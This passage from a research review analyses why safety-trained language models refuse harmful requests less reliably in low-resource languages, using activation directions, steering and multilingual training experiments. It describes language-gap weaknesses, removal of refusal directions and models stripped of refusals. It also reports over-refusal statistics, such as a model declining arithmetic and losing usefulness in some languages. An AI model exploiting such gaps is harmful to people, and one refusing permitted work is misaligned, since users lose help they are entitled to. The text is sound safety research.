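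Models that reason before answering can show a different pattern. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports that after training that relies on the model's own reasoning, the trained and untrained versions diverged strongly throughout the output on safety questions but very little on general questions. *ShallowDefend* (2026) studies a model of the same name that assesses a conversation before deciding whether to refuse. It found that the divergence was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision, and then faded. In that model, safety training acted mostly on the decision, which came later than in an ordinary chat model.

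A model's internal state can also register harm that its answer doesn't reflect. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that this signal gets clearer as a harmful answer gets longer. The signal is strong only if researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and it is weak in the tokens of the answer itself. Shallow alignment therefore describes a model's behaviour more than its ability to detect harm.

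### The same refusal in another language

"I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and the Polish "Przepraszam, ale nie mogę pomóc" mean nearly the same thing, but they are different sequences of tokens. A model trained on plenty of Polish can probably continue a Polish apology, just as the base models above could continue an English one. But English safety training might not train it to start the apology in Polish.

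Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose training raises the probability of opening with "I'm sorry" after a harmful English request from 2% to 95%, which multiplies its odds by 931. After a Polish request, the model would normally reply in Polish, so suppose the English opening starts at only 0.01%. The same multiplication raises it to about 8.5%. If training didn't also raise the probability of "Przepraszam" ("I'm sorry" in Polish), the model would usually comply. Reliable refusals would require training to make the Polish opening more likely too, or to make the English one likely enough to outweigh the model's tendency to reply in the user's language.

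Nobody appears to have measured the depth of safety training separately for different request languages, so the link between shallow alignment and weak refusals outside English is an inference. Repeating the token-by-token comparison with Polish requests and answers would test it. If the refusal habit is tied to English openings, the early divergence should be smaller in Polish than in English.

The closest evidence comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), who recorded the first tokens typical of refusals in three models in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. Refusals usually began in the language of the request. All three models used "Ich" in German, for instance, and Japanese words in Japanese. Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support Japanese, so its 8-billion-parameter version may have learned to refuse in Japanese without much Japanese safety data. But it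 refused less reliably in Japanese, complying with 25% of harmful requests, compared with 3.5% in German and 1.9% in English.

Llama complied with 82.9% of harmful Yoruba requests, and when it refused, its typical first token was "I", the same as in English. It may never have learned to open a refusal in Yoruba and only occasionally fallen back on the English opening. This is uncertain because the list gives only the first token, and Yoruba words can also begin with "I". Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B did have Yoruba openings, yet they complied with 74% and 57% of the requests, so knowing how to begin a refusal in a language doesn't ensure that a model will use it.

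Refusals are also structured differently across languages. Government AI safety institutes jointly tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that in these tests, refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid direct rejection, which would seem impolite. In Farsi, the models often gave an explanation before refusing, while in English they opened with "I cannot". In Cantonese, they sometimes described legal alternatives without stating a refusal.

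An indirect opening may commit a model less firmly to refusing. In five languages, including Malay and Telugu, the two models sometimes began with a warning and then gave partly harmful instructions. They did this in English too, especially on privacy questions, so politeness in other languages can't be the whole cause. The institutes based these observations on a single run per language and, for most languages, only a few reviewers.

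Harmful requests in other languages can trigger a stock English refusal very reliably, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is the clearest example. When Krasnodębska and colleagues tested it on 1,400 harmful requests in each of twelve European languages, it almost always replied with the same English sentence, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Only about 1% of its answers to German requests were in German, and 24% of its answers to Czech requests were in Czech, the highest share among the eleven languages other than English. Its unsafe-answer rate was zero in English and below 2% in every other language.

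Other models in the same test show that refusing in the user's language can also work. Qwen2.5-14B tended to answer in the language of the request, and its unsafe-answer rate never rose much above 5%. Llama-3.1-8B nearly always answered in the language of the request, but its rate ranged from under 1% in English and German to 35% in Latvian. The language of the refusal alone therefore doesn't predict how reliably a model refuses. English-only training can change that language, though. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that a small Llama model replied in the wrong language more often after such training.

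The gpt-oss result is limited evidence about training. OpenAI has not published the model's safety data, so the reliable refusals could come from multilingual examples that all end in the same English sentence. The model's many false refusals in Neuwinger and colleagues' test suggest that some of its safety outside English may come from a general tendency to refuse. And because gpt-oss-20b writes out its reasoning before it answers, that reasoning may determine the refusal before the apology begins.

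## What measurements inside the model show

A model that answers a harmful request in Amharic may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm and answered anyway. To find out which, researchers record the model's internal activity while it processes the request.

### The harmfulness direction

Each layer of a language model turns every token into a list of several thousand numbers, called an activation. The activation at the last token of a request can draw on everything before it, so researchers usually measure there. An activation is a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. If harmful requests tend to land in one part of that space and harmless ones in another, the line from the average harmless point to the average harmful one gives the harmfulness direction $v$. The harmfulness score $s(x)$ is how far a request lies along it:

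$$v = \frac{\mu_H - \mu_N}{\lVert \mu_H - \mu_N \rVert}, \qquad s(x) = h(x)\cdot v$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation for request $x$ at one chosen layer, $\mu_H$ is the average activation over a set of harmful requests, and $\mu_N$ is the average over harmless ones. Dividing by the length of the difference makes $v$ one unit long.

Suppose there were only two dimensions, with the harmful average at $(4, 3)$ and the harmless average at $(1, -1)$. The difference is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, so $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. A new request at $(3, 2)$ scores $3 \times 0.6 + 2 \times 0.8 = 3.4$. That is closer to the harmful average, which scores 4.8, than to the harmless one, which scores −0.2.

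Researchers find a refusal direction by comparing requests that the model refuses with requests that it answers. They don't always distinguish the two kinds of direction. Wang and colleagues, for example, use the term "refusal direction" for one they found by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, after dropping the harmful requests that the model was not inclined to refuse. To test whether a direction affects refusals or only accompanies them, researchers remove it from the model's activity and see whether the model refuses less often.

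### Harm that the model registers but does not refuse

Aziz and colleagues measured harmfulness scores in three models and 23 languages. They sorted the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. Ten languages had more than 1% of it, seven had between 0.1% and 1%, and six had less than 0.1% (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). Every language had the same 572 harmful and 500 harmless test requests, mostly in machine translation. The table shows how many the models refused, in percent:

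| Model | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, medium-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Harmless, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 | 13.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 | 5.9 |
| Average | 87.9 | 78.9 | 43.9 | 9.8 |

The other 56.1% of harmful low-resource requests did not all get harmful answers, because GPT-4o-mini, which labelled the replies, was instructed to count garbled or irrelevant ones as non-refusals. In some languages, the measured refusal rate also depends heavily on the judge. Llama's refusal rate in Japanese was 57% according to GPT-4o-mini, 65% according to a second judge and 95% according to a third. The low-resource averages varied less. In the four low-resource languages that the second judge could handle, switching to it changed each model's average refusal rate for harmful requests by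 less than four percentage points.

Aziz and colleagues derived the harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages together and scored requests in the other languages along it. They measured separation by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and far above 0.5 even in the worst. In several cases it was high even though the model seldom refused.

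However, the harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower on average. An invented example shows how a model can separate harmful from harmless requests and still not refuse the harmful ones. Suppose harmless English requests average 0 along the direction, harmful ones average 10, and the model refuses anything that scores 6 or higher. In Swahili, harmless requests score between −2 and 0 and harmful ones between 1 and 3. Every harmful Swahili request scores above every harmless one, so the AUC is 1, but none reaches 6, so the model refuses none of them. Adding 5 to every Swahili score would make the model refuse all the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones.

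Real scores overlap more than this, but the models behaved in roughly this way. When the researchers added some of the harmfulness direction to a model's activity, the model refused more of the harmful requests in low-resource languages, and refusals peaked at a larger addition than in high-resource languages. This is the main evidence for recognition without action. The model has information that distinguishes harmful requests, but the signal it computes by itself is often too weak to produce a refusal, and strengthening that signal makes it refuse.

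"Recognition" may be too strong a word, though. A high AUC means that someone who knows the direction can detect harmfulness from the activations, but it doesn't guarantee that the model's later layers use that information.

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found a similar split in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model built for English and the major Indian languages. They used 100 harmful requests, each with a harmless counterpart, in English and five Indian languages. In the middle of the network, the harmfulness directions of English and the Indian languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.90, on a scale where 1 means identical directions, 0 means directions at right angles and −1 means opposite directions. But the distance between the averages for harmful and harmless requests was 37 in English and only 22 to 25 in the other languages.

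The change in activity that accompanied a refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness direction and was largest in the last layers. Sarvam-30B sends each token through a few of its 128 specialised sub-networks, or experts. The experts that responded to harm overlapped much less between languages in the last layer than in the middle layers. The model therefore seems to represent harm similarly across languages but produce refusals in a more language-specific way.

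Adding the harmfulness direction at every step of the answer made Sarvam-30B refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only 4% of harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same size produced refusals about 13% of the time. The model reasons mostly in English before it answers, so the details may not carry over to models that answer directly.

### Failures that a weak signal does not explain

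Aziz and colleagues used their diagnosis to build a classifier that adds the direction only to requests it flags as harmful. Some harmful requests still got through, and the main reason differed between models. In Gemma, the classifier had failed to recognise 94% of these requests as harmful. In Qwen, it had correctly flagged 68% of them, but the model didn't refuse even with the added direction. Llama's failures were split about evenly between the two kinds.

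Qwen's results in Amharic are the most extreme. The classifier flagged 84% of the harmful requests, but 52% of all harmful requests were flagged and still not refused. Without any intervention, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful and 5.4% of harmless Amharic requests, so its few refusals were unrelated to whether a request was harmful. A low score alone can't explain this. Perhaps Qwen writes Amharic too poorly to produce a recognisable refusal.

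The harmful requests came from safety tests such as AdvBench, and the harmless ones were everyday instructions from Alpaca. The two sets also differ in subject and style, so a direction that separates them may partly reflect whether a request mentions crime, not just whether it is harmful.

In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) used a stricter comparison. They had a language model rewrite each of 385 AdvBench requests into a harmless version with the same sentence structure and length, then machine-translated both versions into 17 languages. Classifiers trained on activations from Llama, Qwen and Aya Expanse distinguished the harmful requests from the harmless ones well in most languages, including Swahili, with an AUC of at least 0.85. In Yoruba and Zulu, the classifiers performed close to chance in the later layers of all three models.

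So recognition also fails in some languages. Aziz and colleagues did find usable separation in Yoruba with their easier comparison. Translation may partly explain the failure here, since the twins differ in only a few words and one mistranslated word could erase the difference. In Swahili, however, the twins remain easy to separate, yet Llama and Qwen refuse few harmful requests. This fits much better with the models recognizing harmful requests but failing to refuse them.

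### How universal the refusal direction is

Wang and colleagues found that a refusal direction taken from English affects refusals in all 14 languages they tested, and that directions taken from German, Chinese or Thai work about as well. In each model, the directions of different languages were also roughly parallel. These results make a rule tied entirely to English wording unlikely, because the directions of different languages would then have little in common.

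Yet Llama-3.1-8B answered most harmful requests in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute this to poor separation between harmful and harmless requests, which formed less distinct clusters outside English. They measured separation with the silhouette score. For each request, let $a$ be its average distance to the others in its own group and $b$ its average distance to those in the other group. The request's score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, and the silhouette score is the average over all requests. It approaches 1 when the clusters are tight and far apart, and is near 0 when they overlap.

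Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the study on Qwen2.5-14B with three more languages: Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. The table puts results from the two studies together:

| Model | Language | Silhouette score | Harmful requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | English | 0.50 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | German | 0.22 | 3.5 |
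| Llama-3.1-8B | Chinese | 0.23 | 11.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yoruba | 0.32 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | English | 0.36 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Belarusian | 0.17 | 24.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Yoruba | 0.09 | 61.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Tajik | 0.07 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Bashkir | 0.05 | 87.9 |

In Qwen, the languages with the least distinct clusters are also the least safe. In Llama, indistinct clusters can't explain why Yoruba is the least safe language, because its clusters are more distinct than German's. Llama separates the clusters in Yoruba but almost never refuses, which looks more like the failure to act that Aziz and colleagues describe.

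Ivanova also found that a direction's effect depends on the language it comes from. The Belarusian direction worked in nearly every language where the English one did, though its effect was weaker in Bashkir. The Bashkir and Tajik directions had almost no effect in Bashkir and Tajik themselves. Ivanova concludes that directions from badly protected languages don't reliably affect refusals in any language. That is a little too strong, since the Tajik direction had a large effect in Belarusian.

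This refines the universality claim more than it contradicts it. Wang and colleagues had already seen that a direction taken from Yoruba transferred poorly, and they limited their claim to languages in which a model refuses reliably. The pattern is also statistically expected, because if a model hardly ever refuses in Bashkir, the Bashkir examples contain little information about refusal.

Adding the English direction did not fully restore refusals in the weakest languages either. Qwen then answered 1% of harmful requests in Belarusian, down from 24%, but it still answered 41% in Bashkir, down from 88%, and 43% in Tajik, down from 92%. The choice of layer may be one reason. Ivanova took the English direction from layer 30, where the Bashkir direction was at right angles to it, but the Bashkir signal matched English best around layers 35 to 40 and the Tajik signal around layers 20 to 25. Measuring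 at a single layer can therefore miss a signal that is present in other layers. These results come from one model and machine translations. Ivanova, who is not a native speaker of any of the three languages, checked the translations using Russian, Turkish and Farsi.

How much languages share internally also varies between models. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) split the activations of Llama, Qwen and Gemma into features and picked out those that best predicted a harmful or harmless answer in each of eight languages. Languages shared these safety features most in the middle layers, but the features predicted the answer best in the late layers. In the late layers of Llama and Qwen, the safety features also pointed in directions similar to those of the features that identify the language, while in Gemma the two stayed mostly separate. Gemma's refusals also held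 up best in low-resource languages in the tests by Aziz and colleagues, but three models are too few to establish a link.

### Less than a tenth of the English signal

The most pessimistic figures come from Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected the translated requests and wrote culturally adapted versions. For each language $\ell$, the researchers took the difference between the harmful and harmless averages, $r_\ell = \mu_H - \mu_N$, without scaling it to length 1. They then calculated how much of the English difference it reproduces:

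$$R_\ell = \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}} \times 100\% = \cos\varphi \;\frac{\lVert r_\ell\rVert}{\lVert r_{\text{en}}\rVert} \times 100\%$$

Here $\varphi$ is the angle between the two differences. A language scores 100% if its difference has the same direction and length as the English one, and 0% if its difference is at right angles to the English one, whatever its length.

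For the plain translations, $R_\ell$ was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language, and negative in six of them. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%, where the cosine was 0.46 and the Swahili difference was 59% as long as the English one. The culturally adapted requests gave similar figures.

A language can have a small $R_\ell$ and a high AUC, because $R_\ell$ measures the size of the gap between harmful and harmless requests, while AUC measures only their order. In the invented Swahili example, the gap is 3, compared with 10 in English, so $R_\ell$ is 30% even though the two groups don't overlap. This difference between the measures explains much of the apparent disagreement with Aziz and colleagues.

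Oppong and colleagues report slightly negative values for Qwen in both Amharic and Swahili, meaning that harmful requests scored lower on average than harmless ones along the English direction. This would normally put the AUC below 0.5. These results do conflict with those of Aziz and colleagues, who used the same model and almost the same layer but found that harmful requests scored higher in both languages.

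The harmless requests are probably the reason. Aziz and colleagues used translations of the same harmless requests in every language. Oppong and colleagues took theirs from different datasets, including a general English–Twi translation collection for Twi and an instruction dataset for Swahili. Their measured differences between harmful and harmless requests therefore also reflect whatever else distinguishes those datasets, which may make $R_\ell$ too low. The same flaw affects their finding that translated and culturally adapted requests gave nearly identical directions, with a cosine of at least 0.95, because both directions start from the same harmless average, which already makes them similar.

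The signal can be much larger with matched twins. The distances and cosines that Kompella and Mahajan report for Sarvam-30B correspond to an $R_\ell$ of roughly 53% to 60% for the Indian languages. Sarvam's developers built the model for those languages, while none of the three models that Oppong and colleagues tested targets African languages, so both results may be right.

Oppong and colleagues interpret the weak signal as a failure to connect understood harm to refusal, but their examples often show a failure to understand. Qwen mistook a Twi request for Wolof and replied in French. Qwen's Amharic was badly corrupted, which may explain why it so often failed to refuse in Amharic even after Aziz and colleagues added the harmfulness direction. In the main text, Oppong and colleagues present Mistral's compliance with a Swahili request for help selling stolen goods as proof that it understood.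 But the native speaker who reviewed the same answers noted that Mistral failed to understand one version of the request and had a limited understanding of the other.

### From the location of a failure to its cause

These measurements can locate a failure, but they don't prove that English-heavy safety data caused it. A weak harmfulness signal in Swahili could come from safety training that strengthened the signal only in English, or from pretraining on too little Swahili. Restoring refusals by adding the direction shows that a stronger signal would help, but not what made it weak.

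Oppong and colleagues also plotted the activations of AfriqueQwen-8B, which had further pretraining on African languages but no safety tuning. Requests in Hausa, Twi and Amharic mostly formed their own clusters, separate from harmful English requests, as they did in the safety-trained models. If that separation exists without safety training, safety data can't be its only cause, and pretraining may contribute. But the plots reduce thousands of dimensions to two, so this is weak evidence at best.

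Meta collected safety data for Llama's supported languages, which include Hindi and Thai but not Greek, Hebrew or Dutch. In tests by Aziz and colleagues, Llama refused 67% of harmful requests in Hindi and 71% in Thai, but 75% in Greek, 77% in Hebrew and 88% in Dutch. Safety data in a language is evidently not the only thing that affects how often Llama refuses. Greek, Hebrew and Dutch may benefit from transfer, or Llama may handle them better. Without knowing how much safety data Meta used for Hindi and Thai, one can't tell whether the data helped little or whether Llama would have refused far less often without it.

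A more direct test would measure the same model before and after safety training. If the gap between harmful and harmless requests is already smaller in Swahili than in English before safety training, pretraining is the likelier cause. If the gaps start out similar and English safety training widens only the English one, the safety data is the cause. This comparison would not explain failures that occur after the model has detected the harm. To explain those, researchers would have to vary the safety data.

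## Safety training on English alone compared with several languages

Researchers can test whether English-heavy safety data causes weak refusals in other languages by training copies of one model on different data and comparing them. Two studies from 2024 are early examples. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen and co-authors reported that safety training in high-resource languages made models safer, while training in low-resource languages helped little. They suspected that pretraining was the bottleneck. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, by Aakanksha and co-authors, introduced a human-annotated set of harmful requests in eight languages and compared SFT with DPO at different proportions of safety examples. Varying that proportion does not test the effect of how much of the safety data is in English.

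Krasnodębska and colleagues built RefusEU to vary the languages used in safety training, and did so in their training runs. These runs are the closest to a direct test of English-only safety training.

### Four mixtures of refusals

RefusEU covers six languages the researchers class as high-resource (English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese) and six they class as low-resource (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian). The requests in every language use the same 14 categories of harm and ten writing styles, such as slang or role play. Each language has 2,889 training pairs and another 1,400 requests for testing, 100 from each category.

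The researchers used DPO to train copies of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B with their refusals removed on four data mixtures. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers. Its last row shows Meta's own models, with their refusals intact.

| Training data | Pairs | 8B: high-resource | 8B: low-resource | 8B: all | 70B: high-resource | 70B: low-resource | 70B: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 59.77 | 58.99 | 59.38 | 67.17 | 68.69 | 67.93 |
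| English only | 2,889 | 1.76 | 3.29 | 2.52 | 1.17 | 9.06 | 5.12 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.56 | 3.85 | 3.20 | 0.59 | 5.18 | 2.89 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.36 | 2.89 | 2.13 | 1.17 | 2.86 | 2.01 |
| Balanced (all twelve) | 34,668 | 1.06 | 5.98 | 3.52 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| Meta's original model | – | 2.02 | 18.49 | 10.25 | 1.61 | 4.42 | 3.01 |

The 70B results look like overfitting to English. After English-only training, the model gave unsafe answers to 0.05% of requests in English, 13.5% in Slovak and 19.8% in Slovenian. Training on the balanced mixture lowered the rate to 0.7% in Slovak and 1.5% in Slovenian, and it did better than English-only training in all six low-resource languages.

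For the 8B model, by contrast, English-only training left fewer unsafe answers than the balanced mixture, and the mixture without any English left the fewest. These figures contradict the paper's text, which says that the balanced mixture had the lowest rates for both model sizes. The balanced mixture also had no clear advantage over English-only training on two multilingual toxicity benchmarks. On RTP-LX, the English-only version gave unsafe answers 0.99% of the time and the balanced version 2.23%. On PolygloToxicityPrompts, both rates were about 3%.

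The paper reports only one run per mixture, so small differences between these runs are weak evidence. Some individual results are odd. The 70B model trained on everything except English gave unsafe answers to 8.25% of Polish requests, despite 2,889 Polish training pairs, compared with 2.12% for the English-only version. The paper also gives two different Polish rates for Meta's original 8B model, 2.25% and 13.21%. The one-point advantage of English-only training on the 8B model could easily be noise. The 70B gap of eight points in low-resource languages is harder to dismiss, because it has the same sign in each of those languages.

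### One language at a time

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on each of the other eleven languages alone. These runs all used the same number of pairs, so they are a fairer comparison than the mixtures. The table shows averages of the published figures, in percent. The last column gives the share of answers in the language of the request (language consistency), averaged over all twelve test languages.

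| Training language | Unsafe answers in that language | Unsafe answers in the other eleven | Language consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9 | 2.7 | 68 |
| French | 1.1 | 3.7 | 50 |
| German | 1.2 | 6.2 | 44 |
| Polish | 3.4 | 8.6 | 62 |
| Czech | 1.2 | 8.9 | 59 |
| Spanish | 0.8 | 8.9 | 63 |
| Italian | 4.7 | 11.4 | 89 |
| Slovenian | 1.6 | 11.6 | 63 |
| Slovak | 5.0 | 11.7 | 65 |
| Portuguese | 4.9 | 12.1 | 85 |
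| Lithuanian | 5.0 | 16.0 | 44 |
| Latvian | 8.1 | 22.0 | 60 |

English was the best language to train on and Latvian the worst. For seven of the other eleven languages, English training pairs worked better than pairs in the language itself. For example, the model gave unsafe answers to 6.2% of Latvian requests after training on English and 8.1% after training on Latvian. This suggests that the English pairs taught the model more than to react to English words, since that alone should have done little for Latvian.

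The Latvian run looks much more like overfitting to the language of the data. After that run, the model still gave unsafe answers to 8.1% of Latvian requests and 35% of English ones. In seven of the twelve runs, the rate of unsafe answers was lowest in the training language, but the English run was not one of them. So a model can learn refusals that are partly tied to one language, though this 8B model seems to do so least when trained on English.

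One possible reason is that Llama learns more from an English example because it saw far more English than Latvian in pretraining. Another is that Meta's earlier safety training linked refusals more strongly to English than to other languages, in which case English pairs would be the quickest way to restore them.

The quality of the pairs might also matter, but it doesn't explain how the training languages ranked. One researcher read 100 pairs per language in machine translation and judged whether the rejected reply was really dangerous. It was in 93 of the English pairs but only 63 of the Latvian ones, so the Latvian pairs would teach a model less about what to avoid. But the count was also 63 for French and only 57 for German, the next best training languages after English.

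Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that safety carries over better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Spanish and Portuguese. Training on Spanish left only 1.9% unsafe answers in Portuguese, and training on Portuguese left 2.1% in Spanish. But relatedness does not reliably predict how well safety carries over. Training on French pairs left 13.4% unsafe answers in Italian, the worst result of the French run, and training on Lithuanian pairs left 13.8% in Latvian, more than twice as many as training on English pairs did.

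### Refusals in the wrong language

The small model often refused in a different language from the request. Before the DPO training, it answered in the language of the request about 91% of the time. After English-only training, that fell to 41% for Czech, 44% for Slovenian and 23% for Slovak. Its low unsafe-answer rate in these languages therefore came largely from replies in another language, probably English, though the paper doesn't specify which.

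If the guess is right, English-only training taught the model to recognise a harmful request in Slovak and answer it with an apology in English. That would be a strange mixture of the narrow rule and the broad one, since the model would refuse requests that contain no English but still word its refusals in English.

The 8B model trained on a balanced mix of languages was no more consistent overall than the English-only version, at about 68% each. It was better in the low-resource languages but worse in French, where it answered in French only 22% of the time. The model trained only on German data answered just 17% of German requests in German, even though every preferred answer in its data was a German refusal.

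DPO may cause this because it can lower the probability of both answers in a pair. A model that already had a strong tendency to refuse in English could revert to an English refusal when DPO suppressed the harmful German reply. The German run would then partly reuse that tendency, so it wouldn't be a clean test of learning from German.

Switching languages may even have made the small model safer. Among the five runs on high-resource languages other than English, the ones that switched most were the safest in low-resource languages:

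| Training language | Consistency in low-resource languages (%) | Unsafe answers there (%) |
|---|---|---|
| German | 13 | 7.7 |
| French | 16 | 3.5 |
| Spanish | 44 | 11.8 |
| Portuguese | 77 | 16.9 |
| Italian | 83 | 14.5 |

The English and Lithuanian runs don't fit neatly into this pattern. The English run had 49% consistency and only 3.3% unsafe answers, while the Lithuanian run switched languages constantly and was still among the least safe. But the pattern may explain why English-only training worked better on the 8B model than on the 70B one. The 70B model nearly always answered in the language of the request, whatever the training mixture. It had to refuse in Slovenian after seeing refusals only in English, and it failed about a fifth of the time. The 8B model may have avoided this problem by refusing in English.

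The two models may also differ in more than size. The team started from models made by others. The small one was a community variant that already switched languages more often than Meta's original, which almost always answered in the language of the request.

### More languages or more data

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training is not enough to make a model safe across languages. This is a sound practical warning about the 70B model, since few developers would accept unsafe answers to a fifth of harmful Slovenian requests. The results are weaker evidence that English-heavy data causes the gap between languages.

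One problem is that the balanced mixture had twelve times as many pairs as the English-only one. Every run went through its data three times, so the balanced run also made about twelve times as many updates. The 70B model might have refused more reliably in Slovenian after training on 34,668 English pairs, but the team didn't test this.

The mixture of six high-resource languages had six times as much data as the English-only mixture but still no Slovenian, Slovak or Latvian. On the 70B model, switching from English-only to this mixture lowered the rate in low-resource languages from 9.06% to 5.18%. Adding the six low-resource languages only doubled the data, yet the rate fell to 0.77%. If only the amount of data mattered, the sixfold increase would probably have helped more than the doubling. So the languages themselves probably matter for the 70B model, although two comparisons with one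 run each can't settle it.

Meta had already trained Llama 3.1 on safety data in its eight supported languages, and removing the starting models' refusals doesn't necessarily erase everything they had learned about refusing. A short English training run could therefore restore refusal behavior that had previously worked in several languages. RefusEU's high-resource group also consists entirely of six of those eight languages, so the division between its groups separates languages with earlier safety training from languages without it.

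The 70B results fit this suspicion. After English-only training, the model was about as safe as Meta's original in the six supported languages (1.17% unsafe answers against 1.61%), but less safe in the other six (9.06% against 4.42%). Training on English pairs seems to have restored the safety Meta had taught directly, but less of the safety that had carried over to other languages. Restoration can't fully explain the 8B results. After English-only training, the 8B model gave unsafe answers to 3.29% of requests in the unsupported languages, far below the 18.49% of Meta's original. In Slovenian, the rate was 2.1%, compared with 33.7%.

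English-only training also removed 96% of the starting 8B model's unsafe answers and 92% of the 70B model's. In low-resource languages, it still removed 87% of the 70B model's unsafe answers. A rule that reacted only to English words could not have produced these reductions. The safer behaviour mostly carried over to other languages, although a gap remains.

The models may have learned to refuse nearly everything. All of RefusEU's training requests are harmful, so nothing in the data discourages a model from refusing harmless ones, and the paper reports no test of false refusals. The concern is plausible because the Llama 3 model that Xue and co-authors trained mostly on refusals and ordinary instructions declined arithmetic problems.

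In a small test, each model was given 50 harmless tasks per language, such as rephrasing a text or writing a polite request, and another model scored the replies from 1 to 5. After English-only training, the 8B model's correctness score rose slightly in high-resource languages, from 3.76 to 3.95. In low-resource languages, it fell from 2.05 to 1.14, close to the lowest possible score, while the balanced version scored 1.71. The English-only model's good safety figures in Latvian and Slovak therefore came with a near-total loss of usefulness in those languages.

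These scores also need caution. For the 8B model trained without English, the paper lists the same six values for fluency as for correctness in the high-resource languages, which looks like a copying mistake. Scores on Global MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, barely change after any of the training, but the test doesn't measure whether a model refuses harmless requests such as rephrasing an email.

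### Training with harmless requests in 44 languages

Neuwinger and colleagues included harmless requests from the start. They built the training part of MSafeTemp from 2,000 English requests and versions derived from them in 44 languages, and used it to train small versions of Apertus, Llama and Olmo. The full SFT mixture has about 208,000 harmful requests with refusals, 201,000 harmless ones with helpful answers, and 1.85 million general instructions. They trained Llama and Olmo on a sample of 400,000 examples in the same proportions.

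Each model then went through a round of DPO on its own answers. For Apertus, 53,184 of the 58,272 pairs concerned harmless requests, so this stage mostly taught the model when not to refuse.

The table gives the results on the HarmBench part of MSafeTemp, which the researchers kept out of training. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Stage | Unsafe answers: English | Unsafe answers: all languages | False refusals: English | False refusals: all languages |
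|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Before | 5.5 | 10.3 | 20.8 | 10.3 |
| | After SFT | 2.4 | 3.0 | 10.2 | 13.4 |
| | After SFT and DPO | 0.9 | 1.4 | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Before | 9.9 | 15.9 | 6.4 | 4.5 |
| | After SFT | 0.7 | 1.7 | 6.4 | 14.1 |
| | After SFT and DPO | 0.2 | 2.0 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Before | 1.3 | 21.5 | 10.3 | 2.7 |
| | After SFT | 1.5 | 4.3 | 10.3 | 28.4 |
| | After SFT and DPO | 0.3 | 2.9 | 10.1 | 19.8 |

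Olmo is the most informative case because it had the largest gap between English and other languages. The new training reduced its rate of unsafe answers from 1.3% to 0.3% on English requests and from 21.5% to 2.9% overall. This training was tiny next to Olmo's pretraining, so the model must already have understood most of these languages well enough to refuse in them. That counts against poor understanding as the main cause of its failures. A shortage of safety data outside English is a more natural explanation, though the success of the new training doesn't prove it.

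But the improvement came with more false refusals outside English. Olmo's rate there rose from 2.7% to 28.4% after SFT and fell only to 19.8% after DPO, while its English rate stayed near 10% throughout. The model had been more lenient outside English and became more cautious there, so part of the drop in unsafe answers may reflect a greater readiness to refuse anything that resembles a harmful request in those languages. The problem may be less serious than these rates imply, because the human experts disputed about a third of the "harmless" labels. Also, in a sample of answers from Apertus and Llama, most of the false refusals that SFT added were partial or hedged rather than outright, which could also be true of Olmo's.

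Apertus and Llama did better. DPO brought Apertus's false refusal rate below its original level and left Llama's within one percentage point of its original level. Before this training, a newer Apertus model, v1.5, gave few unsafe answers (2.3%) but refused 23.2% of the harmless requests. The training lowered these rates to 1.3% and 6.0%. Multilingual safety data therefore doesn't have to make a model refuse more harmless requests, if it comes with enough harmless examples.

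On OR-Bench's English requests, which are meant to be harmless, however, Llama's refusals rose from 4.6% to 24.8%, although the researchers' judge classified about a fifth of those requests as harmful. Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 84.0% to 68.5%. The improvement in safety looks smaller on MultiJail, a test from outside the project. Llama's rate of unsafe answers in languages other than English fell from 3.3% to 0.9% on that test, while Apertus-8B's didn't improve after SFT (2.1% before and 2.3% after).

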